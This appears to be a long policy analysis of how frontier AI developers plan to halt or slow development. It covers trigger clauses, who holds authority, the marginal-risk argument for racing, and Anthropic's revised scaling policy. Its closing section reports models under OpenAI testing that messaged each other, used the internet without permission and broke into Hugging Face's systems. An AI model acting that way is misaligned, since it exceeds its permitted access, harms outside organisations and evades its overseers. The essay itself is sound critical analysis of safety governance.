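Meta changed its wording more abruptly. Its instruction for a model at the highest level of risk went from "Stop" in the 2025 framework to "Develop with Mitigations" in the 2026 framework. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the earlier stop was only meant to last until Meta found adequate safeguards. But when nobody knows whether the safeguards are adequate, the new wording lets Meta keep working while it finds out, whereas the old wording required it to wait.

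Companies might defend the weaker wording as more honest, since a developer that doubts it would stop should not promise to. A vague promise may also be worth more than a firm one if the developer would keep only the vague one. This is a reasonable argument for changing a promise, but a company that makes it is also admitting that its original promise was unreliable.

The same changes made it harder to tell who could order a halt. In 2025 Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response to a warning, but the institute's reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. The reviewers found no board power over deployment decisions at Meta.

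xAI has thresholds too, but the reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release. They also found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A threshold without consequences is only a measurement.

### The plans against the five-part test

| Developer | Trigger | Action | Authority | Resources | Rehearsal or outside check |
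|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evidence that safety methods cannot prevent catastrophe; no measure set | Publish the evidence and warn the world's institutions | Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in high-risk cases | None specified for a halt | Exercises promised in 2024; outside reviews of risk reports |
| OpenAI | Critical ability; alert unresolved after 30 minutes | Halt until safeguards meet the standard; pause the activity | Leadership, with board oversight; senior reviewers can each veto a training run | Monitoring at about 20% of the computing power it covers | Simulated attacks on research systems |
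| Google DeepMind | Warning level for a dangerous ability | Draw up a response plan, with no commitment to halt | Internal councils; unclear who could insist on a halt | None specified for a halt | No formal audit |
| Meta | Thresholds not disclosed | Develop with mitigations | No board power over deployment | None specified for a halt | No audit mechanism |
| xAI | Thresholds, but no data on ability to do AI research | No procedure that links thresholds to release | No defined decision-maker | Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team | No audit or oversight body |

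The developers' plans are weakest on resources. A developer that stopped training frontier models would still have to pay its staff and suppliers while customers left for newer products. The FCA asks even small brokers to estimate the cost of winding down, but none of these developers appears to have published a similar estimate. The group Guidelight reported in August 2026 that AI developers were missing response plans.

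OpenAI does best in the table, mostly because of the rules it announced in August. Of the five developers, only Anthropic has an entry that begins with the failure of alignment itself. No developer has a working procedure for stopping if it concludes that its whole approach has failed.

### Eight conditions that all have to hold

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a longer plan for the research itself, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The plan is to train models not to pursue harmful goals, to contain the damage if some do so anyway, and to use AI systems to help align their more capable successors. One co-author discusses the paper in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025).

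Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, considers this the best plan from any frontier developer. The author wrote most of the essay in 2025, and admits to being unsure how far companies' plans had moved on by the time it appeared. The criticism is that Google DeepMind's plan works only if many things go right together. Dickens lists eight:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
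2. Once a new ability appears, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell accurately which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when a model has them.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or spot easily that it is misaligned, or manage safely without aligning it.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment, even when other uses would pay better.
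7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

If each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Raising the chance for the whole plan to 90% would require each condition to have about a 98.7% chance of holding.

But the conditions are not independent. If AI improves steadily, for instance, there is more time to work out safeguards and learn which abilities are dangerous. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the problem is easy, in which case each condition has a 98% chance of holding, and a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 58% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance of holding overall, but the plan now works 68% of the time. If all eight conditions always held or failed together, it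 would work 90% of the time.

Dependence between the conditions can also lower the plan's chance of success. Conditions 7 and 8 conflict, because alignment research may need a very capable AI while safety needs a less capable one. If no two of the eight conditions ever failed together, their 10% chances of failure would add up to 80%, and the plan would work only 20% of the time. So if we know only that each condition is 90% likely, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

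Fallbacks change the calculation too:

| Assumption, with each condition 90% likely | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Independent conditions, no fallback | 43% |
| Conditions linked by whether the problem is easy or hard | 68% |
| Independent, and half of all failed conditions can be rescued | 66% |
| Independent, with one separate backup plan that works half the time | 72% |
| The same backup, but it also needs condition 4 to hold | 67% |

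A backup plan that works half the time raises the chance of success from 43% to 72%. It helps less if it relies on something the main plan also needs. For example, a promise to stop when tests reveal danger doesn't help if the tests miss the danger.

Dickens argues for "breadth-first" plans, in which several actions each depend on a different condition, so the plan can still work if some of them fail. To illustrate with invented numbers that are not from the essay, three independent approaches with a 50% chance each would give an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. Dickens credits Google DeepMind with some breadth because it plans both to train models well and to limit the harm if that fails. Dickens asks every developer to publish what it will do if a step in its main plan fails, and asks governments to require plans for a set list of scenarios, including different speeds of AI progress.

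### The case for plans of this kind

A defender of Google DeepMind could say that the list treats each condition as all-or-nothing, when most are matters of degree. For example, AI might improve faster than expected but still slowly enough for the company to respond. The review *On Google's Safety Plan* argues that AI has already made fairly sudden jumps, such as those between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. A reply from the paper's side says that these jumps are well within the paper's definition of steady progress and that the plan should handle larger ones. What looks like a jump to users may have looked gradual to the people training the model. The reply also concedes that steady progress can be very fast, and that the assumption of steady progress could be wrong.

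A defender could add that nobody can write detailed instructions today for systems that do not exist yet. Alyeska's precise forecast of how much oil its crews would recover made its plan worse, because nothing supported the precision. Google DeepMind prefers methods it could put into use at short notice, and expects to learn from each model before building the next. If condition 5 starts to look doubtful, researchers can revise the plan, so multiplying eight probabilities underestimates its chance of success.

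This is a good reply to the arithmetic but a weaker one to the demand for a contingency plan, because correcting course depends on noticing the problem in time, which takes us back to conditions 1 to 4. A company also doesn't need to know anything about future AI to decide who may order a halt, work out how long it could pay its staff without a new product, or plan what it would tell its customers, because these questions are about the company itself and it already has most of the information.

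One commenter on the essay doubted that breadth would help in the worst case, because if an AI could become vastly superhuman without warning during a single 16-hour training run, no plan that started afterwards would matter. The commenter is right about that case, which is a reason to prepare for slower failures, where a plan could still make a difference.

### How outside reviewers grade the plans

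The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its Summer 2026 index. Its staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

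Existential safety, meaning readiness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, had the lowest grades of any area. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received an F.

According to the institute's summary, no company scored above a C-. This is true, but it suggests that at least one company earned a C-, and the highest grade in the table is a D+. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table but a C+ in part of the text.

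Even a D+ may overstate the quality of the planning, because only one of the four indicators in this area concerns strategy. The others cover internal monitoring, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and put them ahead because of their research and the help they gave other scientists. A company can therefore outscore its rivals without having a better idea of what to do if the research fails.

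One reviewer objected to companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". But detection can prevent harm if people act on it. OpenAI tries to link detection to action with a rule that an unresolved alert leads to a pause after 30 minutes. The company introduced the rule in August, too late to affect the grades.

The reviewers' own views also matter here. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned a UN conference of "big, flashing red warning lights" as the index came out. David Krueger of the University of Montreal had initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from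 AI. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

A panel less worried about extinction would probably have given higher grades, but it would also have found that the companies had not published a strategy. The choice between a D+ and a C is a matter of opinion, but anyone can check that the documents lack halt clauses and do not name decision-makers.

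### What insiders said in September 2026

People inside the companies were saying similar things by the autumn. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several statements from early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself and that people might be unable to control, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

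Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to do so.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that he did not think any developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He did not say that alignment was impossible.

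These statements are worth taking seriously because Hubinger and Pachocki know the unpublished research and had little to gain commercially from making them, but they are still personal judgements. Hubinger did not derive his 10% from a model that others can check, and three people who spoke publicly may not represent their colleagues. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical because, he said, technology companies had a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

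Hubinger's statement is close to what Anthropic promised for its pessimistic scenario, because someone with access to the evidence warned the public that the problem was unsolved and the danger serious. But he did so in a personal post, and Anthropic did not declare that it had entered that scenario. The warning also did not have the intended effect on the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the country could not pause because China would not.

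Three weeks after Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases that link to the essay in their opening. Under the guidelines, the chief scientist can veto a training run, so Pachocki, who holds that post, can act on his own warning by blocking individual runs. OpenAI has not said what it would do if he kept vetoing them.

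## What AI developers say they will do if a rival gets ahead

If Pachocki kept vetoing OpenAI's training runs, a rival would probably overtake the company within months. In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that includes a plan for being overtaken. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that depend on what their rivals do, and the newer rules mostly let a company continue development.

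### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI worried in its Charter that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

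This is a real contingency plan because it assumes that OpenAI has lost. It was also easy to promise in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory without shareholders.

The trigger includes a number, but whether a rival has reached it is a matter of opinion. One OpenAI researcher might put the rival's chance of success at 30% and another at 70%, and both could be reasonable. Executives who expect to win also won't accept that the rival is ahead. Someone at OpenAI then has to judge whether the rival's values are good enough, and the company has a commercial reason to say no.

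The action is even vaguer. Assistance could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over data centres and closing ChatGPT, and the rival would have to want the help. OpenAI did not say in the Charter who would decide, where the money for the change would come from or how anyone would practise it.

OpenAI has not stopped competing. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they had delayed the company's next flagship model for safety reasons. A delay means they still intended to build it. Yet the Charter's condition no longer looks remote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same day that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the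 Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival, but to keep competing, OpenAI's leaders need only deny that Anthropic is ahead, that AGI is two years away or that Anthropic's values are right.

The Charter is also silent about a careless rival. OpenAI promised to help only a project that it trusted.

### How a careless rival can lower OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires it to halt development at the Critical level, also allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has changed the risk and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

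The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a dangerous virus, a terrorist blocked by OpenAI's filters can use that model instead. The filters then prevent little harm but still block some legitimate biologists.

The argument that OpenAI's model adds less risk when a rival's is already dangerous is much weaker for failures of alignment. If a rival's model might escape human control, an OpenAI model that might also escape is no less dangerous, because the world then has two such models instead of one.

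The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer adopted this clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. The public announcement is the best protection against this, because it lets outsiders object. But OpenAI makes each of the judgements itself and does not need anyone's agreement.

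### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, said the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The pause did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

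Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was the collective action problem that METR had warned of in 2023. The old policy had aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what others did. But Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The rewritten policy is therefore a contingency plan for a rival getting ahead, in which case Anthropic plans to continue developing its models.

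Anthropic now lists separately what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work centrally and have AI search the records for threats. It recommends that the industry go further, with developers able to argue strongly that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

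Publishing both lists is unusually candid. Readers can see how far the planned safeguards fall short of what Anthropic itself considers safe, which is similar to what Clarke wanted from the oil companies. But Clarke's honest planner would admit the shortfall while asking the public for permission, and Anthropic doesn't need anyone's permission.

Critics could point to the timing of the rewrite. On 10 February, two weeks before it, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time, had not crossed it, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The old promise was getting closer to constraining the company. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since the company must have started such a thorough rewrite well before that date.

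### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic replaced the general promise with three competitor-contingent commitments, safety promises that depend on what rival developers do. They appear in Appendix A of the policy. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Anthropic's name for the scenario | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
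| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to develop one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its overall risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
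| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is ahead. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has the lead would not apply, and its commitment to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful. If the rival has a single good safeguard, Anthropic would try to copy it without stopping work.

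The same is true when the careless rival is level with Anthropic or slightly behind. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would therefore seldom have clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up, so the case without a binding commitment may be the normal one in the industry.

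Anthropic's promise to delay, in Appendix A, also applies only once it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, whereas a good wind-down plan would put the burden of proof on continuing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, so a rival that keeps its progress secret makes it less likely that Anthropic has to stop.

Anthropic may still pause if it wants to, a point it clarified in April after readers of the February version asked about it. It now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Amodei goes further, writing that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Neither statement sets a specific trigger. Anthropic later chose to delay a training run, which is some evidence that it means what it says, but rivals and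 regulators cannot plan around a choice the company has not yet made.

### Who approves a decision to go ahead

Anthropic's main safeguard in the uncovered case is procedural. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the report relies on the marginal-risk argument, it has to cover more. This is the argument that a developer may proceed because its model adds little to the risk that rivals' models create anyway. When Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and uses this argument as part of its case, it must:

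- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out any benefits of continuing;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic's version improves on METR's 2023 exception by naming who must agree. But it requires less of the company beforehand, since Anthropic only has to describe its other efforts to prevent the danger, not exhaust them.

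The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting its terms, which may include deciding whether the argument has played a major role. The officer is one of the two people who would lose the final say if it had.

The approval may also come late. A report covers models already in use on a given date, and Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports. It must then discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The board and the trust could refuse to approve that report, but by then the model might have been doing research for months.

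It is hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trustees are. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, closely read the first version of the filing and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Still, trustees without shares have less to lose from a delay than executives do, so their approval has some value.

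### What the November threshold statement activates

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes, or expects, AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research.

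"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of training by nine in a year, doubling the rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic must also expect the trend to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, in the safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment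 was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the whole company's rate of progress.

The difference matters for working out what Anthropic now has to do. Several sets of provisions could apply.

**Planned safeguards.** Anthropic's plans for this threshold include doing ambitious security research, keeping central records of AI development, testing alignment systematically, and attacking its own safeguards to find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These plans now apply, and some of the work began earlier. But many come from a roadmap of goals that Anthropic says "are not hard commitments".

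Anthropic's policy requires an outside expert to review a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an independent researcher would need. The policy defines "highly capable" model by model, and Anthropic has not said that any current model qualifies, so it could argue that this duty has not started. Anthropic also promises outside review at the threshold in its summary of planned safeguards, but according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the rest of the policy.

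The condition for a delay because Anthropic leads has two parts. The first covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November statement may satisfy it. The second requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic has not said that it has such evidence.

**A delay to match careful competitors** requires strong evidence that every competitor at the threshold can show it has contained the risk. Anthropic has not said this either.

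The November statement therefore gives Anthropic more safety work to do and more to report, but it doesn't oblige the company to delay a model. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

Outsiders can't easily check the trigger. METR had access to an uncensored version of Anthropic's August risk report, and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of two. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, almost four months passed before the company said so, equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the ordinary rate. The November decision also depended on forecasts, which METR lists among the things Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Zinner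 notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Setting a trigger on expectations is still a good idea, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind the doubling is already finished. Anthropic solved the problem of acting too late, but in doing so it made its reasoning somewhat harder for others to check.

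### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Whether the argument for continuing is right depends on a few numbers. Suppose two developers are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and whichever succeeds first determines what happens. The careful developer's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the careless developer's 20%. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

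| What the careful developer does | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, so the careless one wins | 20% | 20% |
| Races and wins half the time | (5% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 12.5% |
| The same, but racing adds 5 points to each | (10% + 25%) ÷ 2 | 17.5% |
| The same, but racing adds 10 points to each | (15% + 30%) ÷ 2 | 22.5% |

If a race makes neither developer less careful, the careful one should take part, because doing so cuts the risk from 20% to 12.5%. But if both skip tests to save time, each system becomes more dangerous. If racing adds more than 7.5 percentage points to the risk, the careful developer makes the world safer by stopping.

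Racing breaks even when the risk it adds equals the careful developer's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two risks, here 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. A developer with only a one-in-four chance of winning can justify racing only if the race adds less than 3.75 points. So the argument gets weaker as a developer falls behind, which is when its managers will most want to use it.

Three other assumptions matter as well.

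A pause may change what others do, as Williams and Freund suggested. If stopping has a one-in-five chance of leading to rules that make the careless developer as safe as the careful one, the risk after stopping falls from 20% to 17%. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 percentage points.

There may be more than one careless developer. If two of them would race each other anyway, the careful developer does less to reduce the pressure to race by leaving. This strengthens the case for staying in, although the careful developer is also less likely to win against more competitors.

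The risk may not depend only on which company wins. If both companies release their systems and the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24%. The careful developer has then added four percentage points to the careless one's 20% risk. To justify its presence, it would have to cut the careless one's risk to below about 15.8%. Amodei thinks this kind of help is possible, because well-built AI should be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

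The hardest problem is knowing which developer is more careful. Suppose two developers each believe that their own risk of causing a catastrophe is 5% and their rival's is 20%, when both are actually 12.5%. Racing adds five percentage points. Each developer calculates that the risk is 20% if it stops and 17.5% if it races, so both race. Each has reasoned correctly from its sincere beliefs, but the true risk is now 17.5%, when it would have been 12.5% if either had stopped.

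People tend to know more about their own safety work than about a rival's, and to think better of their own motives. An outside assessment of both companies would therefore help more than a better calculation by either. Anthropic's risk reports have to compare its safeguards with its competitors', but Anthropic writes the comparison itself and cannot see most of what its competitors do.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

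Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarized the company's case to *Time* magazine in February 2026, saying he did not think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that outsiders had often thought the old promise was more binding than it was. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

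Karnofsky's point makes the change look smaller, but it also suggests that people were relying on a promise Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw. The old promise still had some value, because Anthropic would have had to break it publicly, and employees and journalists could have asked why. If Anthropic carries on today in a case that Appendix A does not cover, it breaks no promise and may not have to explain itself until the next risk report.

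Amodei's defence, which depends less on marginal risk, is that Anthropic lowers everyone's risk through a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that a careful practice is possible and others copy it. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In the calculation above, this would make Anthropic's rival less careless.

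Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that it justifies being in front. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to join, and that even its highest safety standards are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example without being first, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could race less and keep much of the benefit. Mowshowitz adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters.

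The two sides disagree about how large the risks and benefits are. Amodei's position depends on Anthropic's own risk being low, its example having a large effect, and its presence speeding up the race only a little. Mowshowitz doubts the first and the third. Amodei's evidence about recruitment comes from someone who wants it to be true, and it shows that rivals became interested in certain practices, not that their models became safer. But critics have no measurement of how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals either.

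The most public attack came on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

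A company that warns about a danger while racing towards it isn't necessarily contradicting itself. According to the marginal-risk argument, a careful company should do both if the race adds little risk. The statement is more persuasive as an objection to a company judging for itself whether that condition is met. The signatories ranged from people who fear AI will cause extinction to people who want it to develop faster, so their number is little evidence of which part of Anthropic's reasoning they reject.

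Anthropic's business makes its neutrality harder to believe. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that its central plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company that depends on winning a race has a strong reason to conclude that the race is safe enough to join. In the same reading, from October, Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later the company announced a delay on its own, so that prediction was too pessimistic, at least about short delays.

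### A coordinated slowdown

Both sides can agree that it would be better if no developer had to choose between stopping alone and racing. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, and a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" took it up in July.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without starting the wider discussion the world needs, and it did not offer to pause first (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company acknowledged that this would be difficult, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Jack Clark, one of its founders, pointed out that hostile countries had nevertheless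 agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, these conditions effectively require both the United States and China to take part, and the proposal is part of a longer effort by Anthropic to build a reputation for safety. The proposal could be sincere even if both points are true, but the first makes it easy to support in public, because a company that will stop only when its Chinese competitors do can be fairly sure it won't have to stop soon.

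By the autumn Amodei was asking for something less than a halt. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies admit outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees.
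2. Democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of development.
3. The United States seeks an agreement on AI safety with China while continuing to restrict exports to it.

The last step asks China to cooperate on slowing down while the United States keeps its lead, and a Chinese government might reasonably refuse those terms. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, which is one of his reasons for calling a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

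In November he asked for a law under which the government would block new models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed nearly the same rule, that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. These similar proposals from the heads of two fierce competitors make an agreement between them look more achievable than it did in June, although neither has committed to obey such a rule before it becomes law.

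Neither company has published terms precise enough for the other to accept. The five-part test shows where the gaps are.

| Part | Most definite proposal | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Altman and Brockman's successive capability thresholds | Which tests count, and what result starts a slowdown |
| Action | Anthropic's June condition that all developers stop together | Whether they stop training, internal use or release, and for how long |
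| Authority | Amodei's proposal that government block unsafe models | Who would decide for developers in different countries |
| Resources | None | Who pays for idle data centres and lost sales |
| Rehearsal | Outside evaluators inside companies | How anyone would find a training run in a place they cannot visit |

Evaluators are the furthest along. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps for other companies. Evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped a training run they knew about, but they would be much less useful against a secret run in another building or country.

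Anthropic has also proposed waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A rival could adopt the same rule immediately, and an evaluator could check whether it was followed. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and two weeks is short compared with a lead of a few months.

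Fear of cheating is the main objection to a slowdown, but cheating is partly a different problem for the public than for the companies. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless developer, let us say that if both slow down, their risks fall to 3% and 10%, and each still wins half the time. The overall risk is then 6.5%. If the careless developer cheats while the careful one slows down, the careless one wins nine times out of ten with its usual risk of 20%, and the overall risk is 18.3%.

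In an example with invented figures, an open race adds five percentage points to each developer's risk, and the danger is 17.5%. An agreement to slow down lowers the danger by 11 points if it holds and raises it by only 0.8 points if a rival cheats, so the public gains from trying one unless the chance of cheating is above about 93%. If racing adds no risk, the danger in an open race is 12.5%, and an agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is below about 51%, so verification matters most to people who think racing does little harm.

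If a rival cheats, the careful company's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%, whichever assumption is right. So the company will want far stronger proof than the public needs, and demanding perfect verification can look prudent while protecting the company's position.

Developers could close some of the gaps without waiting for a treaty. Each could state which competitors would have to stop with it, what test result would make it stop, and what evidence it would accept that the others had stopped. Anthropic could add such a promise to Appendix A, which already contains its commitments for when it leads and for when all its competitors are careful.

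## What AI developers did when safeguards failed in summer 2026

A developer can slow down without first reaching an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after models under test got into other organisations' computer systems. Both had already published safety policies, so readers can compare what they did with what they said they would do.

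### The warnings OpenAI passed over

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Well before the attack, in late May, a team had noticed models exchanging messages and using the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June, a security tool had also raised an alert about related activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

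On 5 July, after the models overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the incident were unaware of the significance of messages another team had seen in May.

OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert. It linked the attack to its models on 20 July and told the public the next day.

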